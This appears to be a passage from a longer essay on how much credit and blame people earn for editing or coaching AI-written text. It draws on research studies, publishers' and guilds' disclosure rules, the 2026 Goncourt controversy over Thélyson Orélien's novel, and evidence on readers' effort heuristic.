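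Editors get little public credit, even when they make extensive changes. In 1980 Gordon Lish, an editor at Knopf, cut the manuscript of Raymond Carver's second major story collection by about half, changed titles and rewrote endings. Carver wrote to him pleading for the book to be stopped, but Knopf published it in 1981 as *What We Talk About When We Talk About Love*. It made Carver famous for a bare style that owed a good deal to Lish's cuts. In 1998 the journalist D. T. Max described the marked-up manuscripts in the New York Times Magazine, and Lish began to get more of both the credit and the blame. Carver's own versions of the stories were published in 2009 as *Beginners*.

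Lish's work on Carver's drafts resembles the heaviest kind of post-editing. He made decisions on every page, and some of what readers admired came from them. Most people still call him the editor because the characters, the situations and much of the surviving wording were Carver's. Someone who halves a model's draft and rewrites its ending can reasonably claim the same kind of credit as Lish.

Someone who edits AI text deserves credit for the editing, but not for the part of the work that Carver did as the writer. The editor didn't do that part, even though no other person did either. Some of the credit that a human writer would have earned may belong to no one, unless it belongs to the people who built the model or wrote the text it was trained on.

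### Less credit and full blame

Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues, in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023), argued that people who use a model's text may earn little credit when it is good but full blame when it is bad. They reasoned that praise normally requires some skill, effort or sacrifice, and the user may have contributed hardly any, whereas carelessness is enough for blame. Suppose a doctor glances at a patient leaflet that a model wrote and hands it out. The doctor deserves little praise if the leaflet is clear and accurate, but is to blame if it gives a dangerous dose, even though the model chose the number, because checking it was the doctor's job.

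Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a report that contained false references, and the possibility that software had invented them did not excuse the firm.

This asymmetry between blame and credit existed before AI. A newspaper editor who lets a libel through shares the blame, but gets little praise for letting a good story through. The asymmetry helps explain why people who work hard on AI text can feel cheated of credit. They spend much of their time checking, which mostly protects them from blame when it succeeds. Someone who spends 90 minutes confirming that thirty references are genuine has added nothing to the text that a reader could admire, so even an honest report of those hours gives them no claim to a writer's praise.

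The argument applies most clearly to people who contribute little. Someone who supplies the plot, rejects the model's outline and rewrites half the sentences has shown skill and effort and can earn credit for those contributions, but is still just as open to blame.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues then tested public opinion in *Credit and blame for AI-generated content* (2024), an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants judged a person who had produced a beneficial or harmful text without AI, with an ordinary language model, or with a model trained further on that person's own writing. They generally gave more credit for a beneficial text when the model was personalised. The type of model had no significant effect on blame for harmful texts, with a partial exception in China. British participants assigned more blame to people who had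 used either model than to people who had used none.

A personalised model doesn't make its owner work harder on the new text, so the additional credit probably has another source. Participants may have been rewarding the work that went into the person's earlier writing, or they may have felt that the style belonged to the person. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Either one weakens a defence based on the hours spent on one particular text, but is more favourable to a columnist who builds a detailed style guide once and reuses it. Participants were judging short invented cases, so their answers may not predict what people say about a real novelist.

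In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (2025), Jessica He, Stephanie Houde and Justin Weisz of IBM surveyed 155 knowledge workers about how much credit an AI partner deserves. Respondents assigned credit according to the type and amount of each contribution and who had taken the initiative. They consistently gave an AI partner less credit than a human partner for an equivalent contribution. This doesn't necessarily mean they would give the remaining credit to the user, since they may have thought that nobody earned it.

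*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2024), by Fiona Draxler and colleagues, reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people produced short texts with personalised AI help. They tended not to see themselves as the owners of AI-generated text, but also tended not to name the AI as an author when they published it. Personalising the model did not change this. The more influence people had over a text, the more they felt it was theirs, which fits the later finding that longer prompts increase psychological ownership.

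In the second study, some participants were also told that the ghostwriter was human. They were more willing to say that the text belonged to the ghostwriter than those told it was AI, but many still put their own name on it. The gap between who people felt owned the text and whom they credited was therefore larger for human ghostwriters than for AI. People gave similar reasons for signing in both cases, and they seem to have extended to AI a custom they already accepted for human ghostwriters.

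A signature is therefore poor evidence that the signer believes they wrote the text. It may mean only that they sent it and take responsibility for it. The participants had little at stake, and someone claiming a prize or a fee would have more reason to convince themselves that they wrote the text.

### What the rules count

Institutions can't investigate how much praise each writer deserves, so they use a simpler measure. Five of them differ widely in how they treat a heavily edited AI draft. They are Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), Amazon's self-publishing service; the Authors Guild, an association of American writers; the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union; the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose authorship criteria many journals follow; and LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI.

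| Rule | What it mainly counts | A machine's draft that a person has edited heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon KDP | Origin of the words | The publisher must report it as AI-generated |
| Authors Guild "Human Authored" mark | Origin of the words | It doesn't qualify if more than a trivial amount of AI text remains |
| Writers Guild contract, 2023 | Origin of the words, with the machine counting as nobody | The human writer can get full credit |
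| Medical journal criteria | Intellectual contribution and responsibility | The person can be an author and must disclose the AI use |
| LessWrong guidance, March 2025 | Minimum time, and checking | It may be acceptable if the person has spent enough time on it |

In September 2023, Amazon introduced a rule requiring authors to report AI-generated text. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), a news post from a company that sells AI writing tools, confirms that in November 2026 authors still had to report AI use. Amazon classes text as AI-generated if a tool created the actual content, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". Text is AI-assisted, and authors don't have to report it, if a person wrote it after brainstorming with AI or used AI to edit, refine or check it.

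Heavy editing therefore doesn't change how Amazon categorizes a text. The writer in the earlier example who replaced 40 of a model's 50 sentences still has to report the other ten. A writer who threw away the whole draft and started again would presumably not have to, since they created the text themselves. Amazon's form asks whether the editing was minimal or extensive, so the company collects some information about effort, but it doesn't use that information to decide the category.

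Amazon's distinction between AI-assisted and AI-generated text depends more on the order of work than the amount. If someone writes an article and has a model polish every sentence, the text is AI-assisted, even if the model changed most of the wording. It is AI-generated if the model wrote the article first and the person then rewrote most of it by hand, though this version could easily contain more of the person's own words. The distinction makes more sense as a rough guide to who first worked out what to say, but it fails when a person gives a model a detailed argument and asks it for the first draft.

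The Authors Guild launched its mark in January 2025. Authors who use it declare that a human being wrote the text, apart from trivial uses of AI such as checking spelling and grammar. Authors make the declaration themselves, backed by a licence agreement, so the mark depends on their honesty, as Amazon's form does. The mark doesn't measure labour, so a novel written in a fortnight can carry it even though one that took two years of coaching an AI can't.

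Screenwriters worried instead that studios would generate a script and then pay a writer the lower fee for revising it. Under the contract they won after their 2023 strike, AI output is not literary material and an AI is not a writer, so a screenwriter hired to rework a machine's script is treated as its first writer. This is the most generous of the five rules to a post-editor, but it was meant to protect writers' pay and credit from the studios and doesn't establish that rewriting a machine's script takes as much work as writing one.

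The same union has long measured writers' contributions. When several people have worked on an original screenplay, a later writer normally needs to have contributed at least half of the final script to share the credit. That threshold resembles Shontell's "more than 50%", but the union's arbiters judge it by reading the drafts and considering the dramatic construction, scenes, characters and dialogue, not by counting lines, pages or hours worked. The union's manual mentions cases in which a writer changed every line of dialogue without significantly changing the screenplay as a whole.

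The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires an author to have contributed substantially to the study's design, data or interpretation; drafted the paper or critically reviewed its intellectual content; approved the final version; and agreed to be accountable for the work. Because an author can review the paper instead of drafting it, a scientist who ran a study and carefully revised a model's draft can qualify. A person who only corrected the language doesn't qualify, even after weeks of work. Neither does a chatbot, because it can't be responsible for the paper's accuracy and integrity.

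LessWrong is the only one of the five to have set a minimum time. In its March 2025 guidance, the site asked people who used AI writing assistance to spend at least one minute per 50 words, which the moderators thought was enough to read the text several times and edit it significantly. That comes to 20 minutes for 1,000 words, compared with about 56 for writing them unaided and four for reading them once. The site also told people to leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand, and to avoid the stock style of an AI assistant.

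Even the rule that counts effort required only 20 minutes, little more than a third of the time unaided writing would take. That minimum was a test of whether a post was fit to publish, not whether its author deserved praise. Moderators also can't easily tell whether someone spent the 20 minutes, and a slow reader could take that long without changing a word.

### The literary disputes of autumn 2026

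In autumn 2026 the Prix Goncourt, France's top literary prize, removed one novel from consideration over suspected AI use, then went to another whose author admitted using some AI. The removed novel was *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was either that or dying") by Thélyson Orélien, the Canadian-Haitian writer whose early drafts Friedman mentions. In September, a social media account called "Balance ton Claude" posted that Pangram had rated excerpts as almost entirely AI-written, according to Glorieux-Stryckman (2026), in *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author after saying it found evidence*.

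On 25 September the Goncourt Academy took the novel off its longlist. The academy, which says its role is to honour literature written by humans, relied on "several credible researchers and journalists" who had concluded that AI very probably produced most of the book. But Hürriyet Daily News' *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations* notes that different detectors had given different results. The academy's president, Philippe Claudel, was firmer a month later. RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026) quotes him as saying that everything converged, whatever the detectors. He also cited revelations of plagiarism. Journalists had found that a 2013 newspaper column by Orélien was almost entirely a lightly edited translation of someone else's article, and that a prize-winning novella from 2010 contained phrases from a 1960 book.

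Orélien denied using AI, called the campaign against him racially motivated and promised a file that would prove he had written the novel. In an October statement, he said he began the book in 2017 and finished a first draft of more than 300 pages in 2019. His Canadian publisher, Boréal, kept the book on sale at that point but said it couldn't verify the manuscript's history before receiving it in September 2025 (Glorieux, 2026, *Quebec publishing house stands by author amid AI allegations*). A dated copy of the 2019 draft would have been strong evidence because it would predate ChatGPT by three years. Within days, however, Orélien gave up compiling his evidence (CP24, 2026, *Quebec author abandons effort to document novel’s origins amid AI allegations*).

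On 21 October Boréal announced that AI had played a part in writing Orélien's novel after all, and that it would neither reprint the novel nor publish anything else by him. It based this on an analysis of metadata, the hidden information stored with a file, in some of the working documents. Boréal didn't know how much AI Orélien had used (The Straits Times, *Canada publisher says novelist Thelyson Orelien used AI to write novel*, 2026), and the traces don't show what the AI did (Legouge, *Cette fois, il ne s’agit plus d’un score*, 2026). The next day Orélien still insisted that he had written the book himself (RTL, *Le livre a été écrit par moi*, 2026).

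Based on the metadata, a model could have drafted whole chapters or polished a manuscript that Orélien spent years writing. Amazon's rule would have required him to report the first but not the second. Boréal's complaint covered both uses. In a statement quoted in La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026), the publisher stressed that he had repeatedly assured it that he never used AI for the novel. The German publisher Rowohlt later cancelled its edition, planned for spring 2027, citing undisclosed AI use. If the two publishers are right, years of work on the story would not have saved the contracts, because they objected to what he had told them as well as to how he had written the novel.

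Philippe Jaenada won the prize on 3 November for *L'Inconnue du quai de Javel*, about the unsolved murder of a young woman in Paris in the late 1940s. The next morning he said on French radio that he had used AI three times for the book. According to Blick's *Philippe Jaenada assume avoir utilisé l'IA pour «L'Inconnue du quai de Javel»* (2026), he included one sentence written entirely by ChatGPT to "play with the reader", made fun of its absurd answers to a technical question, and used it for technical research. He told only the jury which sentence ChatGPT had written. Days later, in RTL's *Si tu veux je t'invente un cliché* (2026), he described it as just half a sentence.

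Under a literal reading of Amazon's rule, even that half-sentence counts as AI-generated text. Hardly anyone would deny Jaenada credit for a very long novel because of it, though. The phrase is a tiny part of the book, and including it as a joke was itself a writer's decision. He defended using AI in general, provided that writers acknowledge it, tame it and don't let it replace them. He was speaking after he had won, when admitting that he had used AI was less risky.

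The French novelist Sébastien Bailly has been open about using AI in his writing, and Fortin-Gauthier, Volpato and Théroux (2026) contrast him with Orélien for that reason in *Quand un écrivain admet utiliser l'IA, en toute transparence*. Coral Hart, however, told the Guardian that she advises authors who use AI not to disclose it, according to Entangled Text. Amazon's rule requires authors to disclose AI use to Amazon but not to readers, so authors who follow her advice would break the rule only if they also kept their AI use from Amazon.

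Hart has some reason to think that disclosing AI use hurts an author. She says she has received tens of thousands of hate messages, and Wilkins calls her a "content creator" because "author" doesn't seem quite accurate. An author who discloses loses credit at once, while one who doesn't loses it only if someone finds out, but then probably loses much more. That risk is smaller for Hart than for a novelist who tours under his own name, because she has 21 pen names, by Entangled Text's count, and would still have the others if readers turned against one.

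## What the extra work does for the text and its readers

People who get little credit for coaching or editing a model may still have good reason to do it if the work improves the text. Readers often take signs of hard work as evidence that a text is worth reading. But the effect on the text and the effect on readers are separate, because readers can value hours of work that left the text no better.

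Chiang claims that writing deserves a reader's attention only if its writer put effort into it, but he adds that effort doesn't guarantee a result worth reading. A dull novel that took ten years is therefore consistent with his claim. Neither its author nor someone who worked seven hours on an AI essay can use the claim to demand readers.

Good work done quickly is a harder test of Chiang's view. Kafka, whom Chiang quotes on what a book should be, wrote "The Judgment" in a single night, though that night took effort and he had years of practice behind him. But a cardboard sign that reads "Bridge out" takes seconds to write and deserves the attention of every driver on the road. Chiang could reply that someone first had to look at the bridge, and for e-mails and business reports he asks only that the writer "put some thought into it". That weaker claim is more plausible, but it concerns thought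 rather than time. A manager who works out in ten minutes what a report should recommend, then has a model write it, has put some thought into it.

With some writing, readers care who made the effort. During the 2024 Olympics, Google advertised its Gemini model by showing a father using it to compose his daughter's fan letter to an athlete, and withdrew the commercial after a backlash. Chiang points out that nobody expects a child's fan letter to be extraordinary. The athlete values it because the child means it, and more eloquent wording wouldn't make up for losing that. An evening of careful prompting by the father wouldn't either, because his daughter still wouldn't have done the work.

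### Editing time and job offers

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) has the largest dataset on whether editing an AI draft helps. It covers 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs on Freelancer.com between January and September 2023. Workers on the site bid for short jobs by naming a price and writing a brief cover letter. In April 2023 the site gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a button that produced a letter tailored to the job. Workers could edit the letter before sending it, and employers couldn't see who had used the button.

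Most people who used the tool barely edited. They sent more than three-quarters of the AI letters within a minute of pressing the button, and only about 5 per cent after five minutes or more. Better writers, judged by how closely their earlier letters had matched the job descriptions, spent longer editing. Those at the 90th percentile on this measure edited for 0.7 minutes longer than those at the 10th, compared with an overall average of 1.2 minutes.

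An extra 3.2 minutes of editing, or one standard deviation, was also associated with a 0.29-percentage-point higher chance of a job offer. That is about 66 per cent of the average rate, since only 0.44 per cent of AI-assisted applications led to an offer. The chance of a callback, meaning that the employer contacted the worker to talk about the job, was about 10 per cent higher than average.

Cui and colleagues warn that this is a correlation. They compared applications by the same worker, so the result can't simply reflect better workers editing more. But workers chose which letters to edit, and they may have put more effort into applications for jobs that suited them or that few others wanted. The measured time also includes anything else they did before submitting, such as reconsidering their price.

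Even if editing caused the whole difference, it would take about 18 hours of editing, spread over some 340 letters, to gain one extra offer. That would be worthwhile for a large contract but not for a small one, so sending the draft unedited may often have been sensible.

The evidence that the tool itself improved tailoring is stronger, because only some workers had access to it. Cui and colleagues compared how the letters of workers with and without access changed after the launch (a difference-in-differences method). Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and actually using the tool raised it by 1.31. These estimates are causal if the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. GPT-4 was released a month before the launch, so the researchers also have to assume that its effect had settled by the launch. The same method suggests that access increased callbacks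 by about 5 per cent, but that result did not hold up when they relaxed their assumptions.

Tailoring here means how much vocabulary the letter shares with the job description, with more weight on words that are rare elsewhere. The measure is crude, but before the tool existed, workers whose letters were one standard deviation more tailored were 17 per cent more likely to get the job. Employers seem to have read a tailored letter as a sign that the worker was interested in the job or suited to it.

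After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 per cent, and tailoring no longer predicted offers. Employers relied more on work histories, and the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score rose by 22 per cent. These figures compare the whole market before and after the launch, with no group of employers unaffected by the tool, so the general spread of ChatGPT may have contributed. Still, the decline began in the first month and was larger among employers who had hired on the site before.

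The link also weakened by 36 per cent for letters written without the site's tool. Applicants who still studied each job description and wrote every letter themselves gained less from that work than before, because employers couldn't distinguish their letters from ones generated with a click. Newcomers without a work history had no other evidence to offer. Overall, though, the researchers found no change in how many jobs employers filled, what they paid or how often workers finished the job.

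### What editing adds to the prose

A job offer measures how persuasive an application was, which is only loosely related to how well it was written. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) had professional writers edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The writers largely agreed on the faults, which the researchers sorted into seven categories, including clichés and unnecessary exposition. Experts who compared versions of the paragraphs mostly preferred those edited by other experts, although automatic editing also showed promise.

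So skilled editing can improve machine prose, at least in single paragraphs by models that are now two years old. Editing a whole book may be different. Nathan Bransford, an author and book editor, reports in *If you think AI can write your book* (2026) that people are asking freelance editors to "humanize" AI novels. He argues that writers overrate ideas and underrate voice and the passages that connect the main scenes, and that a novel should contain no filler. If he is right, rewriting only the important chapters can't fix an AI novel, and editing one properly could take nearly as much work as writing it. But his test is weak evidence that models can't write in a writer's voice, because he asked Claude Opus 5.5 for an opening scene in his style with a one-sentence prompt and judged the imitation himself.

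Ordinary people may add less than professionals. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed short stories along a chain of contributors. The first wrote a plan, the second wrote a draft, and others reviewed and revised it twice. GPT-4 Turbo filled every role in some chains, and people filled every role in others. In the rest, a person took one role and the model did the rest of the work. Separate non-expert raters scored the stories for creativity from 1 to 7.

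The all-AI stories averaged 5.10 and the all-human ones 4.35. When people did only the revising, the average was 4.54, and when they only wrote reviews for the model to act on, it was 5.33. With about 24 chains of each kind, neither of these averages differed reliably from the all-AI average, so it isn't clear that human revision made the stories worse, though there is no sign that it made them better. The contrast with Chakrabarty and colleagues probably comes from who did the editing and who judged it, since professional writers dislike clichés that many other readers don't mind.

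Zhang and colleagues studied e-mails, proposals and cover letters, and found that AI help lowered both the workload and writers' sense of ownership. Quality ratings changed little overall, though they dropped modestly for the proposals. A comparison across genres is rough, but it suggests that AI help mainly made the task easier, and that the loss of ownership didn't bring a better text.

Texts that take more human work may tend to be worse, because people work hardest on the drafts that need it most. Do and colleagues found that editors of audio descriptions changed poor drafts far more than good ones. In *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of AI image editing, a participant who wanted a more specific look than the AI delivered said that "the effort I put in did not converge."

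### Whether edited AI text is more uniform

An excellent essay can still resemble hundreds of others on the same subject. Rating texts one at a time doesn't measure this, so researchers compare texts written to the same prompt. Li, Hu and colleagues used a program to represent each story's meaning as a list of numbers, then calculated how much each story differed from the others, where 0 meant identical.

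| What people did | Average difference between stories |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.19 |
| Reviewed the story twice | 0.21 |
| Wrote the draft | 0.28 |
| Wrote the plan | 0.36 |
| Revised the story twice | 0.40 |
| Everything | 0.53 |

Even when a person revised twice, the stories were more alike than those people wrote entirely by themselves. Having people write reviews made almost no difference, apparently because the model's revisions rarely used much of the advice. Having them write a plan, which could be as short as 60 words, made the final stories more varied than having them write the whole draft. Stories from human plans and stories with human drafts were about equally varied at first, but the model's later revisions removed more of the variety that came from the drafts.

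This is encouraging for people who coach a model, since a short plan helped a lot and the planned stories were rated close to the all-AI ones. It is less encouraging for someone who writes a draft and then lets a model polish it repeatedly. In the all-AI chains, the model mostly reworded and elaborated what was there, while people in the all-human chains more often cut or transformed characters and events. However, the experiment used one old model, and the contributors were strangers to one another. A writer who planned a story and then checked every revision against the plan might preserve more of it.

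*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compared 6,875 essays under five conditions and found that AI raised their quality and made them more alike in some aspects of structure, but more varied in other respects, such as the range of perspectives. More specific prompts to the same model also made the depth of argument more varied. A language model scored the essays, so the gains in quality need confirmation from human readers.

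In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI handed in essays containing much more machine-written text, yet the essays were hardly more alike than those of students without access. All the essays closely resembled the reading material that both groups were writing about, which may have left little room for AI to make them more uniform.

Rewriting by hand doesn't completely remove a model's influence. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, asked 47 people questions about a short story by O. Henry. People who saw a complete AI answer wrote answers closer to it in wording and sentiment than people who hadn't seen it. A model's text can affect people's writing even if they don't accept it, as the suggestions did in *Reactive Writers*.

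### What readers infer from effort

Readers rarely see how a text was produced, so they guess. In 2004, the psychologist Justin Kruger and colleagues proposed that people use effort as a shortcut for judging quality, which they called the effort heuristic. In one experiment, people who believed a poet had spent 18 hours on a poem rated it more highly than people who read the same poem but believed it had taken 4. Similar experiments with paintings and a suit of armour gave the same result, and the effect was stronger when the object's quality was hard to judge.

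If readers still judge this way, they should rate a text lower when told that a model wrote it. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) tested this with two stories of about 200 words by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the 254 readers saw a human author's name, others saw Claude's, and the rest saw no name. They estimated that the story had taken 148 minutes to write when it had a human name, 75 when it had no name and 6 when it had Claude's. But their ratings barely differed, averaging 4.72 out of 7 with a human name, 4.37 with no name and 4.52 with Claude's. None of the differences in ratings was significant, though the sample was too small to detect a slight penalty for Claude's name.

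Within each group, readers who thought the story had taken longer to produce also enjoyed it more. This fits the effort heuristic, but people who enjoyed a story may equally have assumed that somebody had worked hard on it. The experiment didn't vary the stated time, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

Larger experiments have found a penalty for disclosing AI use. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023) found that telling readers about AI use lowered their ratings of emotional first-person poems but made no meaningful difference for short stories. The same researchers' later paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, combined 16 experiments with about 27,000 participants. Readers rated identical creative writing 6.2 per cent lower on average when they believed that AI had produced it, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. In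 three of the experiments, the penalty vanished or reversed once the researchers statistically controlled for how much effort readers thought the text had taken. Controlling for how authentic the text seemed had a broadly similar effect, so effort may be only part of the explanation.

Describing AI text as a collaboration did not reliably improve readers' opinions of it in these experiments. In one, readers penalised a story about equally whether they thought a person had used an AI tool or the AI was the author. But calling a text a collaboration doesn't tell readers how much work the person did. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) found that readers lowered their ratings most when AI had generated new content, so they do seem to care what the person contributed.

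*Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that evidence of the creative process, such as videos and records of time spent, partly improved people's views of AI works. The study surveyed 70 people, mostly students, and did not randomly vary what they learned about the process. A proper test would give everyone the same AI-assisted text and vary only how long they are told someone worked on it. Todasco and Cesare call for such an experiment.

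Learning that AI helped write a text can also lower readers' opinion of the writer. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, showed 261 people in Japan texts such as apologies, news reports and diary entries. The readers rated the supposed author, were told that AI had written or edited a certain percentage of the text, and then rated the author again. Ratings of the author's trustworthiness, care, competence and likability generally fell, most steeply for social and personal writing. In 103 comments, readers mentioned a lack of human effort, mostly when the stated share of AI text was at least half. Asking the same questions again right after the disclosure probably encouraged people to change their answers, so the drop may be smaller in ordinary reading.

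In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) described imaginary cases to 727 people and found that the writer's effort made no significant difference to whether people thought disclosing AI use was necessary. It mattered more whether the writer had steered the model, whether they could have managed without it, and how much of its text they had used directly. Readers wanted disclosure more when the writer had let the model lead, but people imagining themselves as the writer felt less need to disclose in that case.

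Whether readers are right to look for effort depends on what they can learn from it. Employers on Freelancer.com had good reason to value tailored letters when writing one meant studying the job, and good reason to stop when it didn't. Someone reading a medical leaflet or a report with thirty references can't easily verify it, so it is useful to know that an editor spent an afternoon checking the sources. This checking makes the text more reliable even if the editor didn't change a word.

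A short story is different, because most of what matters is on the page. Learning that it took a week may reasonably make a reader admire the author more, but it doesn't make the story better. Readers are also bad at guessing the time. Those who saw a human name on a 200-word story guessed that it took 148 minutes to write, when Claude had produced it from a short prompt. At the 18 words a minute that Joshi and Vogel measured, a person would write a story of that length in 11 minutes, though a professional may well spend longer.

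### Drafting as thinking

The work of writing can also benefit the writer, even if it does nothing for the reader. Chiang cites the linguist Emily Bender's point that teachers don't set essays because the world needs more of them. Students write essays to strengthen their thinking, so Chiang compares using ChatGPT for an assignment to bringing a forklift into the weight room. Driving the forklift for as long as other people lift weights wouldn't help, because it exercises different muscles. But the comparison applies best to education, since many business documents are written because someone needs the document, not to train the writer.

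Outside education, the usual argument is that people discover what they think by drafting. Suppose the writer of the essay about the closed mill types that the town declined because its young people left. Halfway through the next sentence, she looks for a date and realises they left after the decline had begun. She found the error only because she had to connect one sentence to the next. If a model had written both sentences smoothly, she might have approved them.

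But a model can also make people think. Parrott found gaps in her ideas when she struggled to answer Claude's questions, much as a student might with a good supervisor. A model could also ask the essayist when the young people left, and it might be more likely than she is to spot the problem. Revising the model's draft can also make her think, if she works out why a paragraph fails and writes a better one. In each case, the writer has to produce her own answer. She thinks much less if she asks the model to find the weaknesses in its own draft and then accepts the corrections.

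The research that Welzel and Vincent review gives some support to Alter's worry that writers who use AI think less. In one survey, knowledge workers who often used AI reported less mental effort and described moving from doing the work to overseeing it. In a study that recorded brain activity, people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connections between brain regions than people who wrote unaided. But weaker connections would be expected if the model did part of the task, so they don't show whether people thought less carefully about the part they kept. Neither result separates people who argued with the model from those who accepted what it wrote.

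A better test would be to question the writer without the text at hand. A consultant who can answer a client's objections in a meeting, and say which recommendation would change if sales fell, has done the thinking the client is paying for, whether while drafting or while challenging a model's output. Even a week of work on the report doesn't amount to that thinking if the consultant has to go back to the model for the answers.
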